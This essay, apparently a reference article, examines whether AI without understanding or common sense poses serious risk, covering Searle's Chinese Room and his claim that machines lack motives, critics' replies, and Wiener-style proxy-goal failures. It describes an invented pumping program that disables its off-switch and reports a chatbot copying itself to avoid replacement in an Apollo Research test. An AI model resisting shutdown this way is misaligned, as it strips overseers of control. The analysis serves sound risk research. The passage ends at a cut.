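# Whether AI without understanding or common sense poses serious risk

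## What it means to lack understanding, and what counts as serious risk

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems translate documents, write computer programs, plan routes and steer vehicles. Philosophers have long disputed whether such systems understand anything, and since the mid-2010s the question has also been part of debates about safety. Some philosophers and computer scientists hold that a machine that processes symbols without grasping their meaning cannot threaten humanity. Others reply that a skilled machine can do damage whether or not it understands anything. Still others worry that a machine with too little common sense will be put in charge of something important.

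Part of the disagreement comes from vague terms. Two people who deny that a machine "understands" may mean quite different things by the word, and "serious risk" can mean anything from one driver drowning to human extinction.

### Four things a machine may lack

Philosophers who say that computers understand nothing usually mean that computers lack *intrinsic meaning*, which is content that a state has for the system itself and not only for those who interpret it. A person's thought about Paris is about Paris for that person, while the ink on a street map is about Paris only because people read it that way. Being about something is called *intentionality*, and a state that has it without an interpreter is said to have *original intentionality*.

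*Functional understanding* is having and using information about a subject well enough to predict, explain and act in new cases. A mechanic shows it when she works out why an unfamiliar engine stalls and what will happen if she swaps a part. The term is useful because it leaves open whether this ability comes with intrinsic meaning.

*Common sense* is the broad everyday knowledge of things, people and purposes that lets a person see what matters in an unfamiliar situation. For example, someone with common sense knows that a guest who asks where the bathroom is wants to use it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a related criticism of AI research from 1965 on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, he argued that formal rules for manipulating symbols could not capture key features of human mental life, and he stressed the background intuitions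 that people never put into words.

Concern for what people want is a disposition to give weight to other people's purposes when choosing what to do. It is easy to confuse with knowing what people want. A swindler has intrinsic meaning, functional understanding and common sense, but he lacks this concern, so he uses his knowledge of what his victim hopes for against her.

*Competence*, by contrast, is the ability to reliably produce a given kind of result, by whatever method. A pocket calculator is competent at arithmetic but arguably has none of the four properties above.

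People also disagree about which of these deserves the plain word "understanding". Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, sorts the usual answers into families. Behaviourists look at what a system can do, which brings understanding close to competence. Functionalists look at how its internal states are organised and what causal role they play. Others require grounding, meaning that the system's internal representations must connect in the right way with perception and action. A behaviourist and a believer in grounding could agree about every output of a program and still disagree over whether it understands. A similar difference may explain why two founders of modern neural-network research disagree. Geoffrey Hinton thinks that today's language models understand language as humans do, while Yann LeCun thinks that current systems do not understand the world. Nguyen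 suspects that such disputes often stem more from philosophical assumptions than from empirical disagreement.

A van in the Thames Estuary shows how the properties can occur separately. In February 2026 an Amazon driver trying to reach Foulness Island, on the English coast, followed satellite navigation onto the Broomway, a footpath that runs about six miles across tidal mud flats. The path is not for vehicles, and even walkers should take a guide. According to Mint's *Wrong turn?*, the coastguard believes at least 100 people have drowned on it over the centuries. The van stood on the flats through high tide, according to The Indian Express' *GPS error leaves Amazon driver stranded on Britain’s deadliest tidal path*. The driver was unhurt, and a farmer later towed the van out.

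Route-finding software is highly competent. In a thin sense it even has functional understanding of roads, since it can work out a route between two places that nobody has paired before. But it lacks common sense. A person who sees mud or open sea ahead will take it into account when deciding whether to drive on, but it makes no difference to the software's calculation unless someone has turned it into data. Even an accurate map would not be enough to fix this. HuffPost's *UK Floods* describes a driver at Hook in Hampshire who followed her satnav in heavy flooding, went into a ditch because she could not see the edge of the road, and waited half an hour for a fire crew. The road was real and the map was presumably correct, but the data did not include the water.

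In both cases the software had no *authority*, meaning the permission and ability to act without a person's approval. A person turned the wheel, but a driverless van could act on the same error without anyone's help.

### The Chinese Room

The best-known argument that computers lack intrinsic meaning comes from the American philosopher John Searle (1932–2025). In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) argued against what he called strong AI, the thesis that a computer with the right program literally understands things and has other mental states. He did not object to weak AI, the use of computers as tools for studying the mind. He illustrated the strong view with a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. The program could answer that the man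 did not eat the hamburger, although this is not in the story, because the programmers had supplied a representation of what people know about restaurants.

Searle's test was to imagine doing the computer's job himself. He sits in a locked room and knows no Chinese, so the characters are squiggles to him. People outside hand in a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with English rules for matching it to the first, then a third with more rules about which characters to hand back. The rules identify characters by shape alone. Unknown to him, the people outside call the three batches "a script", "a story" and "questions". They call the rules "a program" and his replies "answers".

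After a while, his Chinese replies are indistinguishable from those of a native speaker. He also answers questions in English about English stories. To an outsider, the two sets of answers look equally good, but he understands the English and none of the Chinese.

A computer running the program has nothing that Searle in the room lacks. So if following the program does not give him an understanding of Chinese, following it cannot, by itself, give one to the computer. Ten years later Searle, in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, put the reasoning into a short deduction:

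1. Computer programs are formal, or syntactic: they operate on symbols without reference to any meaning.
2. Human minds have mental contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax alone neither amounts to semantics nor suffices for it.
4. Therefore programs alone neither amount to minds nor suffice for them.

The dispute is over whether manipulating symbols (syntax) is enough to give them meaning (semantics). To argue that it isn't, Searle imagined the man in the room getting bored and deciding to treat the characters as chess moves, while an onlooker at the window treats them as predictions about the stock market. Nothing in the symbols determines who is right, so any meaning they have was assigned by somebody.

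The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland objected that this assumes what it ought to prove. Someone who waves a magnet in a dark room sees no light, and might wrongly conclude that light cannot be electromagnetic. Perhaps someone who shuffles symbols by hand and notices no meaning is making the same mistake. Searle answered that magnets have physical powers that research could later uncover, whereas formal symbols can only bring about the next step of the program. He added that if the Churchlands meant the physical powers of the hardware, they had abandoned strong AI, which treats the hardware as irrelevant.

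The most common objection is the systems reply, which holds that the whole system understands Chinese, including the man, rule book, scratch paper and stored characters. The man is only one component, like the processor in a computer. Searle replied that the man could memorise everything and do all the steps in his head, even outside the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not know that the Chinese word for hamburger refers to hamburgers.

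The computer scientist John McCarthy objected in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), comparing the man in the room to Mr. Hyde and the process in his head to Dr. Jekyll. He argued that Hyde understands no Chinese but Jekyll does, provided that certain other conditions hold. The philosopher David Cole imagined somebody asking the room in Chinese how tall it is, or what it had for breakfast. The answers would not be Searle's. If they belong to anyone, they belong to someone with a different history, and Searle's ignorance of Chinese does not prove that this someone is ignorant of it too. Searle replied that the only evidence for such views is the room's good answers, and that whether good answers are enough is the point in dispute. He is right about that, but his own confidence that nobody in the room understands rests on the man's report, which on Cole's account comes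 from the wrong person.

Defenders of the robot reply concede that a computer shut in a room doesn't know what its symbols mean, but they argue that with cameras, wheels and arms it could learn what a hamburger is roughly as a child does, by seeing and handling things. Searle first responded that this gives up the idea that thinking is only symbol manipulation. He then imagined himself inside the robot, where some of the characters he receives come from the camera and some of those he hands back move the robot, but he doesn't know this. He has more symbols to match, but he understands no more than before. Several philosophers, including Daniel Dennett and Jerry Fodor, have still endorsed versions of the robot reply.

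Searle thought his argument also applied to neural networks, the kind of program behind today's language models. He replaced the man in the Chinese room with a gymnasium full of English speakers who do the work of the network's nodes and connections, and none of them knows Chinese. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Jack Copeland thought Searle's mistake was especially clear in this version, because the fact that none of these people understands Chinese doesn't imply that the simulation as a whole understands nothing.

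Searle stipulated that the man's answers are perfect, and this is the most important feature of the story for the question of risk. His argument concerns what happens, or fails to happen, while a program runs, and it sets no limit on what the program can do. In a 1990 exchange of letters in The New York Review of Books, he said he had no doubt that people could in principle build computers that exceed human beings at many kinds of activity, and he compared them to motorcycles, which outrun any sprinter. He also did not claim to have shown that machines cannot think. In his view, brains are machines, and an artefact made of some other material might have a mind if it had causal powers equivalent to a brain's, but running a program is not enough to supply those powers.

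His slogan was that simulation is not duplication. A computer model of digestion does not digest pizza, and a simulated rainstorm does not end a drought. The slogan offers limited reassurance about risk, because a program's output can have real effects whether or not the machine understands it. A chess program that understands nothing of chess can still take its opponent's queen. The biologist John Maynard Smith, on the other side of the 1990 exchange, described a computer that could drive a car in traffic, which was then still out of reach. Its program would have to recognize the patterns in a flat screen image that correspond to a car approaching on the wrong side of the road. He thought it would then be trivial to connect the result to the brakes, with no need for a little man inside to read a message. If the program failed to recognize the approaching car, the brakes would not engage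 and a real collision would follow.

### Levels of risk and kinds of harm

A risk to individuals is serious if it could kill or badly injure people, or cause them to lose their liberty or livelihood. The Broomway van was a near miss of this kind. A risk to institutions or economies is serious if it could damage something many people depend on, such as a hospital network, a payment system or an electricity grid, and the harm could spread well beyond the people first affected. A serious risk to humanity is usually called an *existential risk*, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

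These levels differ in the number of victims and in whether society can recover. After a fatal product defect, regulators can order a recall, and after a bank collapses, a government can rebuild the banking system. Humanity could not recover from an existential catastrophe. An argument can also succeed at one level and be irrelevant at another. For example, a proof that no machine will ever exterminate humanity would not rule out a badly programmed machine giving a patient the wrong dose.

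How the harm comes about also matters. An *accident* is harm that nobody intended. *Misuse* is harm that a person intended and used the machine to cause. *Strategic harm* results from a system's own planning. The system compares courses of action by how well they serve its objective, and the one it chooses involves the harm. A satnav also plans, but its plan for reaching Foulness Island did not rely on endangering the van, so that case was an accident.

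It can be hard to tell an accident from strategic harm. Suppose a program that trades shares finds that planting a false rumour raises its profits, and selects a plan that includes one for that reason. It makes more sense to class this as strategic harm, even if the program's owners never wanted a fraud and would call it an accident. The remedies differ, since better data might have kept the van off the mud, but better data about the stock market could make the trading program more effective at fraud. The definition doesn't require the program to have desires in the way a person does, though people disagree about whether a program can do much planning of this sort without them.

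Responsibility differs too. When someone misuses a machine, that person has a motive and is to blame, while the machine may understand nothing. In a 2014 passage quoted in The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Searle drew a similar contrast between robots that people program to kill and machines that act on their own desires. Accidents fit neither category, so the contrast does not cover all the risks.

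### The main positions

Searle holds that without meaning there is no threat. He argues that superintelligent computers will not rise up by themselves, because they have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency" (quoted in Hibbard (2014), *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"*). Other critics of AI, including some opponents of autonomous weapons, think machines are dangerous because they are too dumb, so a system that cannot tell what matters in a situation may turn a small problem into a catastrophe before any person steps in. Others hold that competence is enough for serious risk, so what matters is what a system can bring about, whether or not its internal states mean anything to it. Some, like Hinton, reject the premise and hold that current systems do understand. Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* goes further and claims that large language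 models fatally undermine Searle's Chinese Room argument.

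## The argument that a machine without meaning has no motives and so is no threat

In October 2014 Searle published *What Your Computer Can't Know*, a review of two books by Oxford philosophers. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* warned that machines far more capable than people could destroy humanity. Luciano Floridi's *The 4th Revolution* claimed that information technology had changed how people understand themselves. Searle thought that both authors had neglected consciousness. With the Chinese Room he had argued only that running a program does not produce understanding. In the review he went on to a conclusion about danger, in roughly these steps:

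1. What happens inside a computer is a series of electrical changes, which count as computation only because conscious people can interpret them that way.
2. So running a program does not make a computer conscious, and computers are not conscious.
3. Without consciousness there are no real beliefs or desires.
4. Without real desires there is no malicious motive.
5. Therefore superintelligent computers that rise up and kill people by themselves are not a real danger.

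Searle's critics have mostly attacked the last step. The earlier ones deserve testing too, since some are much weaker than others.

### Whether computers are conscious

Searle distinguishes things that exist whatever people think, such as mountains and molecules, from things that depend on people's attitudes, such as money and marriage. He puts machine computation in the second group. In passages quoted in *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence* (2017), he says that when he adds 2 and 2, the computation is real and intrinsic, but his pocket calculator only goes through electrical changes that people interpret as addition. Preston traces the idea to the definition of computation in terms of 0s and 1s. No voltage is a 0 or a 1 by its physical nature, so somebody has to assign the digits. This claim goes further than his Chinese Room argument, where Searle accepted that the computer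 handles symbols and denied only that they mean anything to it.

In a published letter, the philosopher Colin McGinn (2014) welcomed the distinction and wrote that much current talk about information confuses the intrinsic kind with the kind that people project onto things. Floridi thought the distinction too crude. In his own letter to The New York Review of Books, he pointed out that whether something is food depends both on the substance and on the organism that eats it, yet sand is never food. Computation may be similar. A person has to read a calculator's display as arithmetic, but nobody could get correct sums out of a brick. In his printed reply, Searle addressed Floridi's larger claims about information but not the food example.

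The outcome of this exchange matters little to the question of danger, because Searle himself says that the electrical changes are real and independent of any observer. If a voltage opens a sluice gate, the valley floods whether or not anyone interprets the voltage as a 1.

The step to consciousness is weaker. If computation is only an interpretation, running a program cannot be what makes something conscious. But a computer is also a physical object, and the argument does not rule out that its physical workings could produce consciousness. Searle partly admits this when he compares an artificial brain with an artificial heart. Engineers found they could build a pump without muscle tissue, and he grants that nobody yet knows how much of the brain's biochemistry an artificial brain would need.

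Peter Levine, a Tufts University professor sympathetic to Searle's argument, restates it without the theory of computation. In *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, he writes that nervous systems both process information and produce consciousness, and that people have built machines that process information but have no idea how to build a conscious one. Levine concedes that Searle does not directly address the view that consciousness arises by itself once processing is complex enough. He responds by asking why, if that view is right, a mouse can feel fear and his laptop cannot. This is a fair challenge, but it assumes that the laptop's processing is more advanced than the mouse's in whatever way matters.

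People still disagree about Searle's premise that computers are not conscious. In *Sorry Geoffrey Hinton, but AI isn’t conscious*, Ball reports that Hinton said in an interview that machines have become conscious, and that the neuroscientist Anil Seth strongly disputes this. Some researchers have tried to settle the question by combining what many theories of consciousness imply into one probability. In *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)*, Hoel (2026) notes that the latest such estimates run from 1 percent to 80 percent, depending on the assumptions. So Searle's premise is a reasonable opinion, but nobody has established it.

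### Needs and volition

The philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden reached a conclusion much like Searle's without relying on his theory of computation. In *Robot says*, Boden (2018) compares AI systems to John Marcher, a character in a Henry James story who finds out too late that nobody has ever really mattered to him. She thought that nothing matters to AI systems either. The essay adapts a talk she gave in Cambridge, and the abstract of *The Margaret Boden Lecture 2018* summarizes her reasoning. People care about things because they have needs, and they accept goals only in relation to those needs. Computers have no needs, so they have no real goals.

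Boden took her list of needs from the psychologist Abraham Maslow, whose 1943 hierarchy starts with food and sleep and ends with self-fulfilment. In passages quoted in *Three rules for any article on AI* (Taylor, 2018), she imagines a man queuing outside a baker's shop for a loaf of rye bread. He may be hungry, or he may want to test the bread for ergot poisoning or put it in a still life. His goal makes sense because of everything else he cares about, and a computer has nothing like that behind its goals. The program AlphaGo felt no satisfaction when it beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, whereas Garry Kasparov was devastated when IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat him in 1997. Boden adds that one can always explain a computer's goals by some person's goals, so responsibility for what it does lies with its makers, sellers and users.

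Boden also claimed that it makes no sense to imagine a future AI with needs, because needs belong to living organisms. Her critics found this the weakest part of her argument. Taylor replied that anything that propagates needs something like food and protection, whether or not it wants them. *meh bots* (2018) agreed that no current computer has anything like human motivation, but said Boden had not explained convincingly why computers could never have it.

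In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo gives a more detailed account of what caring would take. He says a machine that cared would need something organised like a living body, whose parts depend on one another and on the surroundings, and which can fall apart if things go wrong. He imagines a robot whose skills fade unless it uses them, but which can overheat when it does. Such a robot would have something at stake in whatever it did. Today's language models have nothing at stake in this sense, because what a model writes does not affect whether the model holds together. But Di Paolo thinks a caring machine is conceivable. If he is right, Boden's argument holds for current computers but not for all possible artefacts.

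In an interview for The British Academy's *Thinking intelligently about artificial intelligence*, Boden said robots would not take over, both because they will not be intelligent enough and because they will not want to. A lack of intelligence would protect people, since a machine that cannot outmanoeuvre them cannot take over, whatever it wants. It is much less clear that a lack of motives would protect them.

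The roboticist Rodney Brooks also thought that machines lacked something like will. In Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), he told worried readers to relax because engineers were nowhere near building a "volitional or intentional" machine, whether benevolent or malevolent. Motherboard quotes him as saying that deep learning, the technique behind most recent progress, gives a machine no intent, overarching goals or wants, all of which a malevolent AI would need. Unlike Searle's, his claim concerns the pace of engineering. He wrote that, with spectacular luck, the next thirty years would bring AI with the intentionality of a lizard, and that robots using it would be useful tools.

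The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, replied to both men at length in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*. The reply points to a tension in Brooks's forecast. To show that nobody knows when human-level AI will come, he cited a study of 95 predictions in which experts did no better than anyone else. Yet he was confident that it was too far off to worry about. Kaj Sotala, who co-wrote the study, objected that the finding should make people less confident both that human-level AI is near and that it is far off.

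Motherboard raised a different concern, that the limited kind of AI Brooks's own company was developing could leave many people without work even if it had no motives.

### Two meanings of "motivation"

Searle anticipated part of the difficulty. In a passage that Hibbard quotes, he accepts that appropriate behaviour is enough for many purposes. If a computer can fly an aeroplane, nobody cares whether it is conscious. But if people are worried about a *maliciously motivated* superintelligence, he says, the malice has to be real, and it cannot be real without consciousness.

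This argument would be a good answer to someone who feared that machines would come to hate us, but Bostrom had a different fear. MIRI points out that his book explicitly takes no position on whether a superintelligence would be conscious. In a note, Bostrom says he thinks Searle is wrong about "true intentionality", but that the question seems irrelevant to the book's concerns. Searle mentions neither passage in his review.

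Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made a similar point in a comment reproduced by FHI, the Future of Humanity Institute that Bostrom directed. He wrote that the main concern is "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". By quality he meant expected utility. For each action open to it, the system takes every possible outcome, multiplies the outcome's score by its probability, and adds up the results:

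$$\text{value of an action} = \sum_{\text{outcomes}} \text{probability of the outcome} \times \text{score of the outcome}$$

The system then takes the action with the highest total score. Russell warned that the scores may leave out things people care about, and that a sufficiently capable system will tend to protect itself and gather resources because doing so helps it complete the task it was given.

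A made-up example shows how such a calculation can lead a program to protect itself. Suppose that a program runs a pumping station and its score is the amount of water delivered in a year. It predicts that it will deliver 100 million litres if it keeps running and none if the operators switch it off, and it puts the chance of a switch-off at 10 percent. Leaving the switch alone therefore gives an expected score of 0.9 × 100 = 90 million litres. Disabling the switch would take pumping time equivalent to 2 million litres but remove the risk, giving an expected score of 98 million. The program therefore disables the switch, even though it has no fear of death and no grudge against the operators.

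"Motivation" can therefore mean conscious wanting, as when a hungry person wants bread. It can also mean whatever in a system ranks outcomes and so determines what the system does, as the water score does in the pumping station. Searle's premises are about conscious wanting, but his conclusion is about what machines will do, which depends on how they rank outcomes.

The argument fails on either meaning of "motivation". If the word means conscious wanting, the premises may all be true, but the conclusion does not follow without the further premise that only conscious wanting could lead a machine to carry out a destructive plan. Searle offers no argument for that premise. If "motivation" means a ranking of outcomes, a machine without it could not plan against us, but the premise that computers have no motivation is false, because any chess program ranks positions.

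Searle denied that Deep Blue literally played chess against Kasparov, because a player has to be conscious of such things as a knight threatening his queen, and Deep Blue was conscious of nothing. MIRI accepts this for the sake of argument, but asks readers to imagine being trapped on a giant chessboard where Deep Blue steers a robotic knight that can crush them. They would want to know which positions it tends to bring about and how good it is at reaching them, and it wouldn't help them to know whether it meets the definition of a chess player. MIRI describes Bostrom's superintelligence as something like Deep Blue with physical objects in place of chess pieces.

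Deep Blue shows that a machine can plan against an opponent without feelings, but not that it could plan in the physical world without them. Chess has a few fixed rules, and both players can see the whole board. A machine planning in the physical world would have to learn how each new environment works. MIRI partly acknowledges this limit of the comparison.

Torres (2017) uses cruder examples in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously* to answer Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, who had cited the view that an AI without feelings would be unable to want or do anything. A bulldozer can wreak havoc in a city after someone wedges the throttle forward with a shoe, and a heat-seeking missile, an example Torres borrowed from Olle Häggström, needs no emotions to hit its target. Neither machine wants anything, and nor does Deep Blue, but they differ in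 how hard they are to evade. The bulldozer goes on pushing in one direction, so people can get out of its path. The missile is harder to evade because it corrects its course when the target turns. Deep Blue is harder still because it works out what its opponent might do to stop it and chooses its moves accordingly.

The philosopher David Chalmers had dealt with Searle's kind of objection in 2010 in *The Singularity*, where he measures intelligence entirely by behaviour for the purposes of his argument. He reasons that if systems produce apparently superintelligent outputs, they will transform the world whether or not they are truly conscious or intelligent. This conditional claim gives no reason to expect such outputs, but it means that anyone who wants to dismiss the danger has to argue that machines will not produce them.

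Searle's defenders could claim that consciousness is necessary for very broad planning. MIRI admits that nobody can rule this out, since nobody knows what consciousness does for human beings. But Searle himself could not easily make this claim, because he held that unconscious computers could outdo people at many activities. The claim would also offer little comfort, because if broad planning requires consciousness, any machine that managed it would be conscious, and the argument that the machine has no real desires would no longer apply.

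### Survival as a means to an end

The same ambiguity affects a more recent dispute about whether chatbots want to survive. In July 2025 Hinton told an audience at the Royal Institution in London about a chatbot that learned it would be replaced and copied itself to another server. He took this as a sign that it really did not want to be shut down. Quanta Magazine looked at transcripts of the test from Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. The researchers had told the chatbot to advance renewable energy at all costs and said that nothing else mattered. They had also given it an email that explained why the company was replacing it and how it might copy itself. Hinton told the magazine that he had relied on a paragraph in a document from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. He also argued that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can form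 subgoals will realise that it has to survive to achieve the goals people gave it.

The test is poor evidence of a spontaneous will to live, since the researchers supplied both the goal and the hint. This fits Boden's view that a computer's goals come from people. But Hinton's general argument does not depend on a spontaneous will to live, and neither does the pumping station case.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell raised a better objection when she told Quanta Magazine that people do not reason the way Hinton describes. Someone fetching a cup of coffee does not first gather all the resources in the world and make sure that nobody can stop them. This is a good reason to doubt that every intelligent system will seek power. The pumping program disables the switch only because its score counts only water, it evaluates plans that involve the switch, and it can reach the switch. Engineers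 could change any of these conditions.

Quanta Magazine also uses Di Paolo's theory against Hinton. The theory holds that survival cannot be a subgoal, because a being that truly cares about anything cares first about continuing to exist. Even if this is right about caring, it gives no reason to think that the pumping program would leave the switch alone. Mitchell herself does not think that lacking real desires makes these systems safe. She said that if people let them act in the real world with access to a bank account, the effects could be catastrophic even if the systems were only playing a role.

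### What remains of Searle's argument

If computers are not conscious, as Searle argues, they cannot act from malice. They will not resent their work, enjoy cruelty or take revenge on their operators. Stories about robot uprisings often depend on such feelings, and people who expect computers to have them may look for the wrong warning signs.

Searle contrasts robots that people program to kill with machines that act on their own desires, but he concedes that he can easily imagine the programmed robots killing everyone they recognise. Levine concludes that the only danger is that people can misuse computers, as they can misuse fire or nuclear reactions. Harvey (2024) reaches a similar conclusion about AI that people build as tools. Such tools have no motivations of their own (the robots "could not care less"), so the blame for any risk may lie entirely with their users.

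But Searle's concession undermines his conclusion. If a program could make robots kill everyone they recognise, as he accepts, then a robot can kill without any desire to. Suppose the programmer meant to write something harmless and produced the same program by mistake. The robots would behave exactly as before, but there would be no malicious person to stop. To be reassured, we would need reason to think that nobody will write such a program by mistake, and that no program will arrive at killing as a means to some other goal. These are engineering questions, which we cannot answer with a theory of consciousness.

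Hibbard, a computer scientist who replied to Searle in 2014, described ways things could go wrong without malice. For example, a machine built to seek people's approval could get it by altering those people. He also expected rival groups to use superintelligent machines against one another and to grow careless as they competed. Humans would be responsible in that case, as Boden and Harvey say, but that would not reduce the harm.

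Floridi, whose book Searle had attacked in the same review, agreed that digital systems cannot think or know, and wrote that they are no cleverer than a toaster. He still saw a pressing problem in what our surroundings increasingly enable such systems to achieve. People have adapted the world to suit these systems, so the systems can replace human beings at more and more tasks without understanding the tasks.

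### Whether a machine without experience would be safer

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel also thinks that a lack of consciousness would make AI safer, though he claims much less for it than Searle does. He proposes that engineers build networks to which as few theories of consciousness as possible could apply. He calls them "qualiaphobic", from *qualia*, the philosophers' term for the felt qualities of experience. His clearest example is a lookup table, an enormous list that pairs every input with a stored output. Even if its answers seemed intelligent, almost nothing inside it would fit a theory of consciousness. Engineers could move existing networks in this direction, for instance by training a shallower network to imitate a deeper one.

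Hoel expects that a machine that knows it is not conscious would have no interests of its own to weigh against being shut down. It would also have no grounds for concluding that its own welfare outweighs humanity's, as a utilitarian machine that believed itself conscious might. Researchers could also retire, reset and stress-test it without worrying that they were mistreating it.

All but the last of these benefits depend on what the machine believes about itself. They require a system that reasons about who matters morally, acts on its conclusions, and has good reason to think that it does not itself matter. The pumping program does no moral reasoning. It disables the switch to deliver water, and adding the information that it has no feelings would not change any of the numbers. Hoel allows that a non-conscious machine might still resist shutdown for the greater good. He also lists dangers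 that would remain, including undetectable deception, dangerous use by people, and reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in the way people score it. His case for the benefits rests on reasoning about how such machines would behave, and he leaves measuring the effect to future experiments.

A result he cites suggests another way his proposal might reduce danger. Anthropic reported finding something like a "global workspace" in Claude. In one theory of consciousness, a global workspace is a shared channel that makes information available to many parts of the brain at once, though critics dispute whether the theory applies to language models. When researchers disabled much of this workspace, the model kept most of its command of language but became worse at reasoning in several steps. If removing the supposed mechanism of consciousness also weakens planning, the resulting machine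 might be safer simply because it is less competent, which would give developers a commercial reason not to build it.

One can also argue that a machine without experience would be more dangerous, because it would be like a sociopath. People hold back from hurting others partly because they know what pain is like and feel something when they see others in pain. A machine without experience might correctly predict that an action will cause pain and not be troubled by it. This argument favours giving machines feelings, and Hoel discusses a proposal to instil something like motherly love.

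A non-conscious machine resembles a sociopath in lacking sympathy, but it doesn't have the desires, such as for money or power, that give a sociopath reasons to exploit people. Its behavior depends on the objective that people gave it or that it acquired in training. An objective can also partly substitute for sympathy. For example, a program that counts injuries heavily against a plan will avoid the injuries it can predict.

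Consciousness also doesn't guarantee sympathy, since human swindlers are conscious. Hoel thinks consciousness has more to do with autonomy than with control, and that anyone who builds conscious AI on purpose would be creating competitors. Di Paolo's example of the robot that can overheat supports Hoel's view, because such a robot might ask to put off a task until tomorrow. Di Paolo used to warn his students that a truly autonomous robot would probably refuse to go to Mars because the trip was too risky. A machine that felt something like motherly love might accept that risk for someone else's sake, but nobody yet knows how to give a machine one feeling and not another.

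## How a machine that follows its goal literally does damage

An objective can substitute for sympathy only if it includes the right things, and people have long found it hard to write down everything they want. The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, imagined a bottle factory whose owner programs it for maximum productivity. The owner may go bankrupt, with a huge stock of bottles he cannot sell, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The factory works as programmed, but the owner did not specify that he wanted only bottles he could sell.

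The number of bottles is a *proxy goal*, a measurable objective that people give a system, or train it on, in place of what they really want. A proxy can work well for years. Here, more bottles mean more profit as long as customers keep buying.

Wiener also thought it quite likely that learning machines would one day help decide when to push the button in a nuclear war. They would have to learn from war games, because enough real nuclear wars to train them would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and sacrifice the nation's survival. He compared such machines to the magic in old stories, which grants wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in factory machinery.

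Wiener argued that the owner of such a machine may fail to stop it because it acts too quickly. The checkers programs of his day could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play, so a machine could already find strategies its makers had not foreseen. If it also acts faster than people can follow, they may not know that they need to intervene until it is too late. He compared them to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls over because he cannot sense his body's position. Wiener concluded that when people cannot interfere in time, they had better be sure that they have given the machine "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

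### Why the things left out suffer

A slightly incomplete goal can produce a much worse result than a complete one. Suppose a system optimises a function of *n* variables, but its objective depends on only *k* of them, where *k* is smaller than *n*. According to Stuart Russell's *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), the system will often set the remaining variables to extreme values, and if people care about one of those variables, they may find the solution highly undesirable.

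The extremes come from competition for resources. A system trying to raise its score moves money, land, energy and time from uses that don't raise the score to uses that do. The same reason applies to each further unit, so it continues until there is nothing left to take or taking more no longer helps. The word "often" in Russell's statement matters because some variables do not compete with the objective, such as the colour of the roof on a factory that maximises bottles.

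The system may even correctly predict the harm it will cause. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Russell responds to Rodney Brooks, who doubts that a machine could be clever enough to subvert human society and still miss the trouble it was causing. Russell answers that the machine may well be aware of the trouble but will not treat it as a problem if people left it out of the goal. Whether a clever machine would notice and correct a mistaken goal is a separate dispute.

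Employers face a similar difficulty, because no contract can cover every situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares the designer of a reward function with the writer of a contract, who also has to turn broad intentions into terms that somebody can apply. But a human contractor fills many of the gaps unprompted. A builder who agrees to put up a garden wall quickly does not need a clause that forbids him to take the bricks from his client's chimney, though a program with neither common sense nor concern for the consequences would. The builder knows that she wants to keep the chimney, and he cares enough about her (or his reputation) to leave it alone.

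### A worked example

Suppose that a town has 12 million pounds to divide among roads (*a*), parks (*b*) and a reserve fund (*c*), so that *a* + *b* + *c* = 12. The residents value all three:

$$\text{true value} = \sqrt{a} + \sqrt{b} + c$$

The square roots mean that roads and parks bring diminishing returns, so the fourth million does less good than the first. The council hands the budget to a program, but its targets mention only roads and parks:

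$$\text{proxy} = \sqrt{a} + \sqrt{b}$$

At the start each item gets 4 million. What the program does next depends on whether it can borrow in the town's name.

| Situation | Roads | Parks | Reserve | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| The program cannot borrow | 6 | 6 | 0 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| The program can borrow 88 million | 50 | 50 | −88 | 14.1 | −73.9 |

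Moving the first million from the reserve to the roads raises the proxy by about 0.24, since √5 is about 2.24 and √4 is 2. It also takes 1 from the reserve, so the residents lose about 0.76 overall. The proxy includes the gain of 0.24 but not the loss of 1, so the program keeps moving money until the reserve is empty or, if it can borrow, until it reaches the borrowing limit.

The program's objective and its rule for choosing are the same in both cases. Only its authority changed, and that raised the loss from 3.1 to almost 82. Diminishing returns make the damage worse. To double the proxy again, from 14.1 to 28.3, the program would have to spend 400 million on roads and parks and leave the town 388 million in debt, and the true value would fall to about −360.

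These sums don't depend on what the letters mean, so the man in Searle's Chinese Room could do them without knowing that *c* was a town's savings. A less competent program, one that was bad at finding lenders or at arithmetic, would do less damage.

An incomplete goal does not always make things worse. If the council's target had been the reserve alone, the program would have cut the roads and parks budgets to zero and put all 12 million into the reserve. The true value would be 12, better than the 8 at the start and close to the best possible result of 12.5. Leaving out roads and parks does little harm in this example because spending on them cannot fall below zero. Leaving out the reserve does severe damage because the reserve matters a great deal and can fall a long way.

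### When the loss has no limit

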